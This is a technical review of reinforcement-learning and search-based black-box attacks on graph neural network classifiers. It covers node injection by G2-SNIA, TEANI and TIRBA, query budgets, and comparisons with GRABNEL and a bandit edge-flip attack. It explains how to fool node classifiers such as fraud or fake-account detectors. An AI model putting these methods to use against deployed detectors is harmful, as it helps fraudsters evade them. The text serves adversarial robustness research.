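An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a whole graph must divide one budget among many targets. Liu and colleagues compared G2A2C with their own method, QUGIA, under the same maximum number of queries per node. QUGIA links each injected node to a target and some of the target's neighbours, so it can attack several nodes at once. When the number of injected nodes was 5% of the number in Cora, QUGIA reduced accuracy to 81.5% and G2A2C to 95.3%. Both figures appear to be percentages of the nodes that the models classified correctly before the attack, since ordinary accuracy on Cora is well below 95%. Liu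 and colleagues attribute G2A2C's weaker result to its focus on single targets, which leaves it without a good way to divide the budget.

Neither the preprint nor the 2023 paper gives a query count. The "extremely limited attacking budgets" in the 2023 abstract refer to changes to the graph. An episode that adds one node and one edge needs one query on the modified graph and one on the original, whose result the attacker can store and reuse. The total therefore depends mainly on how long training lasts. The preprint's agent trains until it goes 100 epochs without improvement. If each epoch covers the 1,000 test nodes once, the last 100 alone require at least 100,000 queries.

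## G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA: later node-injection agents

G2A2C has to learn both which features to give a new node and which existing node to link it to. Three later agents, G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA, mainly learn to choose the features. G2-SNIA and TEANI always link the new node only to the target, and TIRBA does the same in its main experiment. In the five-account network, this is the easiest injection to carry out, because T's owner controls both ends of the new friendship. The direct link also ensures that the new node affects the victim model's prediction for the target.

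### G2-SNIA: pushing the target towards a chosen label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced G2-SNIA (Gradient-free Generalizable Single Node Injection Attack) in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker chooses a label in advance and succeeds only if the model gives the target that label. For instance, a fraudster might want the model to label an account as a charity, and would not benefit if it labeled the account as a private user. *GAIM* (2024) uses a different attack to test both this goal and the goal of causing any misclassification. It reports slightly weaker results for chosen labels, because forcing a node into a particular class is harder than moving it out of its original class.

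The state contains the target, the chosen label and the graph with the new node as built so far. The agent represents the target by averaging its features with those of its neighbours, weighted as in a GCN. It represents the chosen label by the mean of these weighted averages over all nodes that the victim model assigns to that label on the original graph. Because the state includes the label, a single policy can handle every combination of target and label.

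The new node starts without any features, and each action adds one word to it. A mask prevents the agent from choosing the same word twice. The episode ends when the node reaches its feature budget, which Chen and colleagues set to the largest number of words in any real document. On Citeseer this is 54 words out of 3,703, which gives about $10^{121}$ possible sets of words. Because the agent adds one word at a time, it chooses among at most 3,703 options per step.

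G2A2C rewards a rise in the loss for the target's original label. G2-SNIA instead rewards a fall in the loss for the chosen label $y$:

$$r_t = \ln p_y(G_{t+1}) - \ln p_y(G_t)$$

Here $p_y(G_t)$ is the probability the victim model assigns to label $y$ after $t$ words. In the earlier three-class example, a target has probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. One change would turn these into 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and another into 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. If the attacker wants the second class, the reward is 0.06 for the first change and 0.34 for the second. If the attacker wants the third class, the reward for the second change is −0.41, even though that change alters the model's prediction. With only two classes, altering the prediction is the same as getting the class the attacker wants.

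The attack is certain to succeed once $p_y$ exceeds one half, and with several classes a lower value may be enough. G2-SNIA has no separate bonus for success. It needs score feedback because a label alone would not show whether a word had brought the target closer to the chosen class.

After training, the policy no longer needs rewards. It picks the most probable word at each step, using only the graph, the features and the class averages. The attacker needs the model's labels on the original graph to compute those averages, but can then build a node for another target without further queries.

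### Proximal policy optimisation

Chen and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). A standard actor-critic method updates the policy once for each batch of experience and then collects a new batch, which for an attacker means making new queries. Updating several times on the same batch would save queries, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often changes the policy so much that its performance collapses. PPO makes such reuse safer by removing the incentive for large changes.

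It compares the new policy with the policy that collected the batch. For an action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, Adv_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, Adv_t\big)$$

where $Adv_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. G2-SNIA uses $\epsilon = 0.1$.

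Suppose the old policy chose a word with probability 0.020, and the word's advantage was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.022 gives a ratio of 1.1 and increases the objective from 0.50 to 0.55. Raising it further to 0.030 gives a ratio of 1.5, but the objective stays at 0.55, so the agent gains nothing on this batch by going above 0.022. If the advantage were −0.5, the agent would likewise gain nothing by lowering the probability below 0.018.

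Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for mistakes. If an update raises the probability of the bad word to 0.030, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped term is −0.55. The objective uses the lower value, −0.75, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down at full strength.

The critic supplies the advantages. At each step, it compares what happened with what it expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

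The advantage is a weighted sum of this difference and the later ones, where each weight is $\gamma\lambda$ times the one before. G2-SNIA uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so a word also gets some credit if it makes later words more effective. The training objective also rewards the policy for varying its choices, so that it doesn't settle on a few words too early.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.76 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping, it averaged −0.39, mainly because training failed badly on one task. They also compared PPO with ACER and A2C, the type of method behind G2A2C, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. These results suggest that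 PPO could learn an attack from fewer queries than A2C, but Chen and colleagues did not train G2-SNIA with both methods.

### G2-SNIA against white-box attacks

Chen and colleagues used Cora, Citeseer and DBLP, a citation network with 16,191 nodes. They attacked 1,000 test nodes on each graph and tried every class as the chosen label. The victim models were a GCN and its variants SGCN, TAGCN and GCNII. GCNII was usually the most resistant.

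The main rival is GB-FGSM, which also adds one word at a time but picks the word with the largest gradient. Chen and colleagues ran it with white-box access to the victim and again with gradients from a surrogate trained on the same labelled nodes. They also tested a simple rule, MostAttr, which gives the new node the words that occur most often in documents with the chosen label. The table shows the success rate against the GCN and GCNII, averaged over the possible labels:

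| Success rate against GCN / GCNII | Cora | Citeseer | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.3 / 14.3% | 16.7 / 16.7% | 25.0 / 25.0% |
| MostAttr | 41.2 / 33.3% | 37.1 / 33.6% | 63.1 / 55.1% |
| GB-FGSM, surrogate | 75.2 / 47.3% | 78.3 / 47.0% | 75.7 / 68.8% |
| G2-SNIA | 76.0 / 54.8% | 81.5 / 62.1% | 76.1 / 73.0% |
| GB-FGSM, white-box | 76.4 / 54.8% | 81.7 / 62.4% | 76.4 / 72.2% |

The rate without an attack is above zero because the count includes nodes that already have the chosen label. Cora has seven classes, so on average one target in seven needs no attack. If these nodes keep their label, G2-SNIA moves about 72% of the remaining targets to the chosen label against the GCN on Cora, and about 47% against GCNII.

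Across the 12 combinations of graph and model, G2-SNIA is within half a percentage point of white-box GB-FGSM in ten and ahead by 0.8 and 1.9 points in the other two. This shows that an agent with access to the model's scores can match a standard gradient attack that has full access to the model. G2-SNIA's solutions may still not be optimal, because GB-FGSM is itself a greedy method that never reconsiders a word.

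The experiment also gives clearer evidence on surrogates than the G2A2C experiments do, because only the source of GB-FGSM's gradients changes. Using a surrogate makes GB-FGSM 1.2 points less effective against the GCN on Cora and 15.4 points less effective against GCNII on Citeseer. G2-SNIA's lead over the best surrogate attack varies in the same way, from 0.3 points against the GCN on DBLP to 15.0 against GCNII on Citeseer. Querying the victim therefore helps most when its architecture is unlike the surrogate's, as Ju and colleagues argued.

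MostAttr needs no training, only the model's labels on the original graph. Against the GCN on DBLP, it still achieves about three-quarters of G2-SNIA's improvement over no attack. On Cora it achieves 44%. Comparing G2-SNIA only with gradient attacks therefore understates its advantage on some graphs and overstates it on others.

Some labels are much harder to reach than others. Against GCNII on Cora, G2-SNIA succeeds for 83.5% of targets when the chosen label is the largest class (726 documents), but for only 16.8% when it is the smallest (131 documents). Without an attack, the figures are 29.5% and 3.7%.

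Chen and colleagues do not test G2-SNIA on new targets, although its name includes the word "generalizable". Its training episodes come from the same 1,000 nodes that they use to measure success. RL-S2V's share of the achievable damage on Cora fell from 95% to 55% when it attacked unseen targets, so G2-SNIA might also do worse on nodes outside its training set.

On Citeseer, the agent needed about 6.6 million queries to overtake the best surrogate attack on the GCN, which needs none. That is 4 evaluation periods of 400 training rounds, with 4,096 steps each. Chen and colleagues describe the training as efficient and estimate that the agent reached this point after about 21 explorations per target and label, but they count an entire episode of 54 words as one exploration, and the agent needs the model's scores after each word. Training then continues until 20 evaluation periods pass without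 improvement, which takes another 33 million queries at the same rate. The final policy beats the surrogate attack by 3.2 points.

### TEANI: choosing features within a budget

TEANI (Targeted Evasion Attack via Node Injection) has the simpler goal of making the model give the target any wrong label. In *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) designed it to limit the number of features on the new node, because a fake document with far more words than a real one would stand out.

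The state is the part of the graph near the target and the unfinished node. Each action adds one feature to that node, as in G2-SNIA. A small GNN summarises the neighbourhood, and the policy network combines this summary with the target's embedding and the features chosen so far. The new node is linked to the target by default, so the agent does not choose an edge.

Zhao and Zhang describe TEANI as relying only on query results. These must include scores, not just labels, as in G2A2C, because the reward depends on the target's classification loss. After each feature, the agent receives the change in that loss, plus a large bonus if the victim model now mislabels the target. The critic also uses the model's output to estimate how well an attack is going.

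A TEANI episode ends as soon as the attack succeeds or the feature budget runs out. This encourages TEANI to use few features, while G2-SNIA always uses its full budget. Discounting strengthens the incentive, because with TEANI's $\gamma$ of 0.95, a success bonus earned with the eighteenth feature is worth only 42% as much at the start of the episode as one earned with the first.

Zhao and Zhang also train TEANI with PPO and penalise it for making the target's neighbourhood look unlike the target. The penalty should make the new node less conspicuous, but it may weaken the attack, because a node that resembles the target tends to support the target's original label.

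Even after training, the attacker has to query the model after every feature to know when to stop. With a budget of 18 features, an attack takes up to 18 queries, plus one on the original graph. Zhao and Zhang don't report the total number of queries for training or for attacks, so their results cannot show whether TEANI uses queries more efficiently than other methods.

In the main experiment, TEANI injects one node with one edge. Zhao and Zhang usually set its feature budget to the average number of features in the graph:

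| Misclassification rate | No attack | Random | G2A2C | TEANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on Cora | 18.4% | 19.5% | 36.3% | 59.7% |
| GCN on Citeseer | 28.7% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 64.2% |
| GCN on Cora-ML | 14.1% | 15.7% | 34.8% | 47.6% |
| GAT on Cora | 16.1% | 19.8% | 33.4% | 58.0% |
| GAT on Citeseer | 27.5% | 30.5% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| GAT on Cora-ML | 16.1% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 37.1% |
| APPNP on Cora | 15.0% | 16.4% | 36.4% | 39.5% |
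| APPNP on Citeseer | 24.3% | 29.8% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| APPNP on Cora-ML | 15.3% | 17.6% | 34.1% | 36.4% |

TEANI has a large lead against GCN and GAT on Cora and Citeseer. Against APPNP, it beats G2A2C by only 0.5 to 3.1 points, and the table gives no measure of variation to show whether such gaps are reliable.

TEANI's paper probably took its 18 figures for G2A2C and two gradient-based attacks, G-NIA and TDGIA, on Cora and Citeseer from the paper that Ju and colleagues published in 2023. All of them match to the last decimal, and new runs against newly trained models would almost certainly have given different numbers. On Citeseer, the earlier paper's GCN mislabelled 21.1% of nodes before the attack, whereas TEANI's mislabelled 28.7%. G2A2C therefore added 28.3 percentage points and TEANI added 35.5, so TEANI's lead falls from 14.8 points to 7.2 when the increases are compared. On Cora,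 both GCNs started at 18.4%, so TEANI's lead stays at 23.4 points.

Part of TEANI's lead over G2A2C may still come from the edge, because G2A2C has to learn where to link its node, while TEANI is given the direct link. However, Zhao and Zhang let G2A2C exceed the average number of features, which should help it.

TEANI can succeed with very few features. With the new node limited to 10 features, the GCN's accuracy on targets in Cora fell below 60%. With 50 features, it fell to about 30%. With five injected nodes instead of one, it fell below 10%. In two successful attacks that Zhao and Zhang show in detail, one new node has five features and the other has one. They present these small numbers as evidence that the attack is hard to notice. But a paper described by one word may be as unusual as one described by a hundred, and a detector could flag either.

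### TIRBA: starting from the second most probable class

TIRBA stands for Target-aware Interaction-guided Reinforcement learning for Black-box node injection Attacks. Lan and Yuan argue that earlier agents weaken their attacks by generating a node's features separately from its edges. TIRBA chooses both in one decision process, and its actor and critic each have a component designed for this.

The actor's encoder combines information about features and edges around the target, so that the generated node suits the place where it will connect. The critic accounts for how the injected node changes the graph's local structure when it estimates the value of a state. Lan and Yuan train both parts with the standard advantage actor-critic objective, as in G2A2C.

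The third component, class-centre guidance, takes the class that the victim model rates second most likely for the target, averages that class's features and steers the new node's features towards the average. G2-SNIA uses a similar class average, but only as information for the agent, which still builds the node from scratch.

The guidance helps by narrowing the search. Cora has 1,433 possible words, which give about $10^{431}$ different sets, most of them useless. The average of a class shows how often each word occurs in its documents, and a trained GNN associates the frequent words with that class. An agent that explores near the average therefore starts with features that already push the target in a useful direction, and only has to adjust them.

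In the five-account network, the second most probable class for T is "genuine", and the genuine accounts have an average feature of −1. An injected friend with this feature changes T's label. A friend with a feature drawn at random between −1 and 1 does so only if the feature is below −0.57, which happens about 21% of the time.

The second most probable class is a sensible choice because it usually takes the smallest change to push the target into it. It isn't always the easiest class to reach, as the differences between labels in G2-SNIA's results show. The method requires score feedback, because a predicted label alone doesn't show which class came second. To compute the averages, the attacker needs class labels for many other nodes, either from the data or from the victim model's predictions.

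Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA with one injected node and one edge. The table shows the GCN's misclassification rate. PGD is a gradient attack:

| Attack on GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| G2A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

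TIRBA also has the highest rate against SGC, APPNP and GAT on all four graphs. Its lead over the next-best attack ranges from 3.7 points (APPNP on Pubmed) to 26.3 points (APPNP on Cora). PGD has the second-highest rate against the GCN on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, ahead of G2A2C, so comparing TIRBA only with earlier agents would overstate its gain.

On Pubmed, random injection alone produces 60% of the increase in misclassification rate that TIRBA achieves against the GCN, and 70% of the increase against SGC. On Cora, it produces only 9% of the increase against the GCN, so something else must explain most of TIRBA's success there.

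### A one-edge budget leaves one decision

The main experiment cannot test the argument for choosing features and edges together, because the new node's only edge goes to the target and the agent chooses only the features. Each episode ends after the agent observes the target, generates one feature vector and receives a reward.

A decision process with a horizon of one has its own name. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call it a contextual bandit: the agent sees a context, picks one action and collects the reward. Here the context is the target $c$ with its surroundings, the action is a feature vector $x$, and the agent's task is

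$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c, x)\big]$$

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) names a long planning horizon and unknown state transitions as two challenges of reinforcement learning that contextual bandits lack. In a bandit, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is enough. TIRBA's agent therefore does not have to sacrifice an early gain for a later one or work out which of several actions produced the reward.

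The critic also has less to do. With one step, the advantage becomes

$$Adv(c, x) = r(c, x) - V(c)$$

and $V(c)$ is simply the average reward that the current policy earns on target $c$. A good estimate makes training less noisy, since the agent can tell a good feature vector from an easy target. It does not help with planning, because nothing follows the first action. The structural change that TIRBA's critic examines also varies little, as it always consists of one new node attached to the target.

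The agent also receives a single reward per episode in RL-S2V's experiment with one deleted edge and in G2A2C's with one node and one edge. G2-SNIA and TEANI add features one at a time, which turns the choice of features back into a sequence. This makes the huge set of combinations manageable, but the order of the features doesn't affect the finished node, so the sequence is a search method rather than an inherent part of the attacker's problem.

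TIRBA faces a multi-step problem only when it may add more nodes or edges. In Lan and Yuan's tests on Cora and Pubmed, larger budgets raised the misclassification rate until it levelled off. But more nodes would help almost any attack, so this increase does not show that the agent plans well. A stronger test would compare TIRBA with a version that chooses each new node for its immediate effect.

### Fractional features and the feature budget

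Ju and colleagues classify the features of Cora and Citeseer as discrete and those of Pubmed as continuous. G2A2C keeps discrete features binary by rounding, and G2-SNIA and TEANI do so by adding whole features. TIRBA has no rounding step, and the class average it steers towards is fractional. If 30% of the documents in a class contain a word, the average for that word is 0.3, a value no real document could have.

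Fractional features also undermine the feature budget. On a graph with binary features, a budget normally limits the number of non-zero entries. The average of several hundred documents has a non-zero entry for every word that occurs in any of them, so a feature vector close to this average would contain far more words than a typical document unless a further step removed the small values. G2-SNIA and TEANI cannot exceed their budgets, because each action adds one feature and the episode ends at the limit.

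Continuous feature values probably help TIRBA in the comparison with G2A2C, since they allow finer control. The results against the GCN fit this explanation. TIRBA leads G2A2C by 30.7 points on Cora and 20.3 on Citeseer, where G2A2C has to round, but by only 7.5 on Pubmed, where neither agent rounds. This evidence is not conclusive, because G2A2C already fools the GCN on most Pubmed targets, which leaves less room for improvement. Running TIRBA on Cora with rounded features would test the explanation directly.

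### How much the class average explains

Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA on Cora and Citeseer with each of its three components removed in turn: the class-centre guidance, the encoder and the structural comparison in the critic. Every removal lowered the misclassification rate. Removing the class-centre guidance caused the largest drop, and removing the encoder also weakened the attack significantly.

This ablation shows that the agent needs the guidance, but it doesn't test the guidance without the agent. A baseline for that would give the injected node the average features of the second most probable class, without any training. MostAttr, the word-frequency rule in G2-SNIA's experiments, is similar to this baseline. It raised the success rate on Cora from 14.3% to 41.2% with binary features and a harder goal, since the attacker had to reach every possible label and not just the easiest one. The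 untrained average might therefore account for a good part of TIRBA's 63.8%.

Ngo and colleagues recommend such baselines for all attacks on GNNs. Their own baseline, L1D-RND, selects nodes by degree and features and changes edges to them. With a budget of one edge on Cora, it made an ordinary GCN mislabel 13.2% of targets, compared with 32.1% for the best of the more complex attacks. Against GNNGuard, a model with a built-in defence, the gap shrank to about two percentage points (6.3% compared with 8.4%). They studied edge changes rather than node injection, but the results show how much a method's advantage can depend on the victim model. The main experiments on G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA include only undefended models.

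Although Lan and Yuan cite TEANI, their comparison leaves it out. The two papers used separately trained models, so the fairest available measure is the number of percentage points that each attack added:

| Points added by TEANI / TIRBA | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41.3 / 44.0 | 35.5 / 42.4 | 33.5 / 37.4 |
| GAT | 41.9 / 30.1 | 42.9 / 32.8 | 21.0 / 28.4 |
| APPNP | 24.5 / 37.3 | 24.2 / 31.6 | 21.1 / 30.1 |

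TIRBA did more damage than TEANI in seven of the nine cases, but TEANI did about 10 to 12 points more against GAT on Cora and Citeseer, with binary features and a fixed budget. Against the GCN on Cora, the two differ by only 2.7 points, a much smaller gap than TIRBA's 30.7-point lead over G2A2C.

Even these differences partly reflect the victim models. Before any attack, APPNP mislabelled 31.4% of Cora nodes in TIRBA's experiment and 15.0% in TEANI's. It did much worse than the GCN in TIRBA's experiment but better in TEANI's, which suggests different data splits or less careful tuning. G2A2C's results varied even more. Its developers reported that it raised APPNP's misclassification rate to 36.4%, but it added only 2.7 points in Lan and Yuan's rerun. Ngo and colleagues found that how a victim model is trained can completely distort comparisons between attacks, so they tune each victim on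 validation data before attacking it.

Lan and Yuan stress that TIRBA works under stringent budgets, but the budgets in their analysis limit the numbers of nodes, edges and features, not the number of queries. An attacker who adds one node with one edge may still have submitted millions of trial versions of that node, as in the training of G2-SNIA.

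## Measured query costs: reinforcement learning against simpler search

An attacker who trains an agent makes most of the queries before the first attack. With a search method, every query goes into attacking a particular target. Training can still be the cheaper option if the attacker spreads its cost over enough targets. If training takes $Q$ queries, each later attack takes $a$, and there are $n$ targets, the average cost per target is

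$$c(n) = \frac{Q}{n} + a$$

The papers on G2A2C, TEANI and TIRBA give no value for $Q$. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who designed a rival attack and ran an agent as a baseline. They had less reason to tune the agent than their own method.

### How many targets justify the training

Suppose that training takes 50,000 queries and the agent then needs one query per target, while exhaustive search needs 12, as for the target with 12 nearby edges described earlier. These numbers are invented. The two methods cost the same when

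$$\frac{50{,}000}{n} + 1 = 12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{50{,}000}{11} \approx 4{,}545.5$$

so the agent is cheaper from 4,546 targets upwards:

| Targets | Agent, queries per target | Exhaustive search, queries per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 501 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 12 |
| 4,546 | just under 12 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 12 |

Cora has only 2,708 nodes, so on that graph the agent would never recover its training cost.

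The calculation also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. On Cora nodes that it could not query, RL-S2V achieved 55% of the possible drop in accuracy. An agent with that success rate would have to average fewer than 6.6 queries per target to match exhaustive search on queries per success. It would need about 8,900 targets to reach that average. A low average also doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular node mislabelled if the agent fails on that node.

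Larger perturbation budgets favour the agent. With up to three deletions among 12 edges, exhaustive search has 298 options, and the break-even point falls to 169 targets if the agent still needs only 50,000 training queries. The agent would probably need more, because it would have to learn which deletions work together.

### Queries per episode

The reward design determines how many training episodes a given number of queries will buy, because a reward at every step also takes a query at every step:

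| Agent | Queries per episode | Episodes from 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V, any number of edges | 1 | 50,000 |
| ReWatt, up to 10 rewirings | up to 10 | at least 5,000 |
| TEANI, up to 18 features | up to 18 | at least 2,777 |
| G2-SNIA on Citeseer, 54 words | 54 | 925 |

The table excludes the single query on the original graph. Each query yields one reward, whether the agent is rewarded at every step or only at the end of an attempt. Rewarding every step therefore saves queries only if the agent learns more from the result for an unfinished graph than it would from the result of another complete attempt.

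Counting episodes can also overstate the number of queries. Because the victim model is fixed, the attacker can store every result and never submit the same graph twice. A target with 12 deletable edges has only 12 modified graphs under a budget of one edge, so training on 1,000 such targets takes at most 12,000 queries, even over 50,000 episodes. This lowers the break-even point in the first example to 1,091 targets. By the end of training, the attacker may have tried every deletion on the training targets, in which case the policy is useful only for new ones. Storing results helps much less when the agent chooses several edges or dozens of features, because it will rarely build the same graph twice.

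### Random search with more than one query

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, included RL-S2V's training queries when they compared it with their own attack, GRABNEL. GRABNEL has no policy to train. It attacks each graph separately and uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a simple statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next query:

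1. Submit a few randomly modified graphs. Record how far the score of the best wrong class lies above or below the score of the correct class.
2. Describe each graph by counting the kinds of neighbourhood its nodes have, and fit a linear regression that predicts the attack loss and the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to look for modified graphs that the regression rates as most promising.
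4. Submit the best candidates, add the results to the data and fit the regression again.
5. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

GRABNEL's genetic algorithm is adapted from the one Dai and colleagues compared with RL-S2V. Their version evaluated every candidate on the victim model, while GRABNEL evaluates candidates on the regression, which requires no queries to the victim. GRABNEL needs score feedback to measure how close each failed attempt came to success.

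Wan and colleagues compared GRABNEL with random search and RL-S2V on the random graphs that Dai and colleagues had used to train models to count connected components. They chose the smallest graphs, with 15 to 20 nodes, and the shallowest victim model, and allowed one edge change that did not alter the true count. GRABNEL could make up to 100 queries per graph and random search up to 400. GRABNEL lowered accuracy more than either of the other methods and needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than RL-S2V.

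Random search was also a strong baseline. Dai and colleagues had given it only one query per graph, which made RL-S2V look much better by comparison. A 15-node graph has 105 node pairs and a 20-node graph has 190, so 400 attempts are enough to test every possible change. A search that picks pairs at random, with repeats, still covers about 98% of them on the smaller graph and 88% on the larger, so it is close to exhaustive.

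Exhaustive search would take at most 28,500 queries for the 150 unseen graphs in Dai and colleagues' original test. RL-S2V trained on 1,500 graphs with one query per episode, so training would reach that total after 19 episodes per training graph.

The size of GRABNEL's advantage depends on how many graphs the attacker wants to attack. If RL-S2V used 100 times as many queries as GRABNEL on a given set, and its policy then worked without queries, the two methods would use the same total number of queries on a set about 100 times as large. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger problems, where neither exhaustive nor random search can cover the options.

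### Committing to one change at a time

For larger budgets, GRABNEL divides its queries into stages. In each stage it tries out single edge changes, then commits to the best one before moving on. To find out how much the regression contributes, Wan and colleagues also tested a version that picks the single changes at random. They allowed 40 queries per permitted edge change, with a maximum of 20,000 per graph. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on collections of film, protein and collaboration graphs:

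| GCN accuracy | IMDB | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Random, all changes at once | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| Random, one change at a time | 46.2% | 10.1% | 49.8% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% |

On every dataset, more than half of GRABNEL's lead over ordinary random search comes from committing to one change at a time. On PROTEINS, its regression adds nothing to the final result. Building an attack step by step therefore helps even without a learned policy, so an agent should beat a random search that also works step by step before its success is credited to reinforcement learning.

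The budgets were generous. For an average PROTEINS graph, with 39 nodes and 73 edges, the attacker could change about 45 node pairs and make about 1,800 queries. When Wan and colleagues cut the budget to one or two changes for such a graph, GRABNEL reduced accuracy to 52.6%, compared with 60.5% for stepwise random search. The regression matters more when good changes are scarce. Wan and colleagues did not run a reinforcement-learning agent on these collections, so the results do not show how one would compare.

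### A bandit attack with 50 queries

In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) ran RL-S2V as a baseline for node classification. Their own method treats the attack as a bandit problem, with single-step decisions like those in TIRBA's main experiment. Each query tests a complete set of at most $B$ edge flips, all at the target node.

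The algorithm keeps a vector $v$ with one entry for each of the graph's $N$ nodes. A high entry means that flipping the link between that node and the target looks promising. The vector starts at zero, and each of $T$ rounds works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 and add a small multiple of it to the vector, giving $v + \delta u$.
2. Flip the target's links to the $B$ nodes with the highest entries.
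3. Submit the graph and compute the loss $L$, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, with a lower limit of $-\kappa$.
4. Replace $v$ with $v - \eta \frac{N}{\delta} L u$, then move it to the nearest point that respects the budget.

The fourth step estimates a gradient from one query. With a single entry, $u$ is either 1 or −1, and the average of the two possible estimates is

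$$\frac{L(v+\delta) - L(v-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

which approximates the slope of the loss. With thousands of entries, the estimate is right on average but extremely noisy in any one round. A more conventional method, zeroth-order optimisation, measures the slope for each entry separately and needs $2N$ queries per round. On Cora that is 5,416 queries, or 108 times the bandit attack's default total of 50.

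With up to five flips and 50 queries per target, the bandit attack fooled the model on more than 80% of targets on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, while RL-S2V reached at most 80%. In a separate test with two flips, RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the bandit attack to reach a similar success rate.

Wang, Li and Zhou do not state whether these query counts include training. They note that RL-S2V has to train an additional network and then uses one query per round during the attack. A trained RL-S2V policy normally proposes one modified graph per target, but in this experiment its success rate rises with the number of queries, which suggests that the agent was still learning or exploring as it attacked. If the counts leave out earlier training, the true gap is larger than a factor of three. If they include it, RL-S2V learned from no more than 15,000 queries over the 100 targets,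 and the comparison does not show how well it would do on further targets.

The experiment also gave RL-S2V a reward based on the same loss as the bandit attack. This put the two methods on equal terms but required score feedback, so it did not test whether RL-S2V could learn from labels alone.

### How much the bandit attack learns

The published settings for node classification are $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. On Cora, the factor $\eta N/\delta$ in the fourth step is 270,800. A typical entry of $u$ is about 0.019, so a loss of 0.5 changes a typical entry of $v$ by about 2,600. The budget rule then limits every entry to 0.3. An update this large erases whatever $v$ contained before.

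After a failed query, the algorithm therefore chooses the nodes with the lowest entries in the latest random direction, and earlier results have almost no influence on the choice. If $\kappa = 0$, a successful query has a loss of zero, so $v$ does not change and the algorithm keeps the successful set. As written, the method then amounts to trying random sets of edges at the target until one works. The released code may scale the update differently, but the published sensitivity test also fits this reading, since changing $\delta$ by a factor of 10,000 moved the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

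Random sets can work well here. Cora has seven classes, so most randomly chosen nodes belong to a different class from the target. Five new links also outnumber the four that an average document has. The paper's random baseline did much worse, but it changes connections between random pairs of nodes. If those pairs can lie anywhere in the graph, most will not affect the target.

RL-S2V may therefore have lost to a method close to repeated random search. Random search also did well in Wan and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would give random search the same 50 queries and restrict it to edges at the target.

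### The regret bound

The bandit attack comes with a mathematical guarantee, which RL-S2V lacks. The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the total loss over $T$ queries and the total loss if the attacker had used the best set $s^*$ every time:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^t)\right] - T\,L(s^*) \;\le\; \Lambda \sqrt{N}\, T^{3/4}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the loss and the budget. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per query:

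$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T} \le \frac{\Lambda\sqrt{N}}{T^{1/4}}$$

The right-hand side approaches zero as the number of queries grows, but only slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many queries.

On Cora with $T = 50$, $\sqrt{N}$ is 52.0 and $T^{1/4}$ is 2.66, so the bound is $19.6\,\Lambda$. If the scores are probabilities, the loss lies between −1 and 1 and the average regret can never exceed 2. The bound therefore says something new only if $\Lambda$ is below about 0.1. Wang, Li and Zhou give

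$$\Lambda = 2\sqrt{\frac{3R_2(C_L R_1 + 1)}{R_1}} + C_L\sqrt{R_2}$$

where $C_L$ measures how quickly the loss can change, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the radii of a ball inside the set of allowed perturbations and a ball around it. Since $R_2$ is at least as large as $R_1$, $\Lambda$ is at least $2\sqrt 3 \approx 3.46$. The bound on Cora is then at least 68, and it would take some 66 million queries to bring it down to 2.

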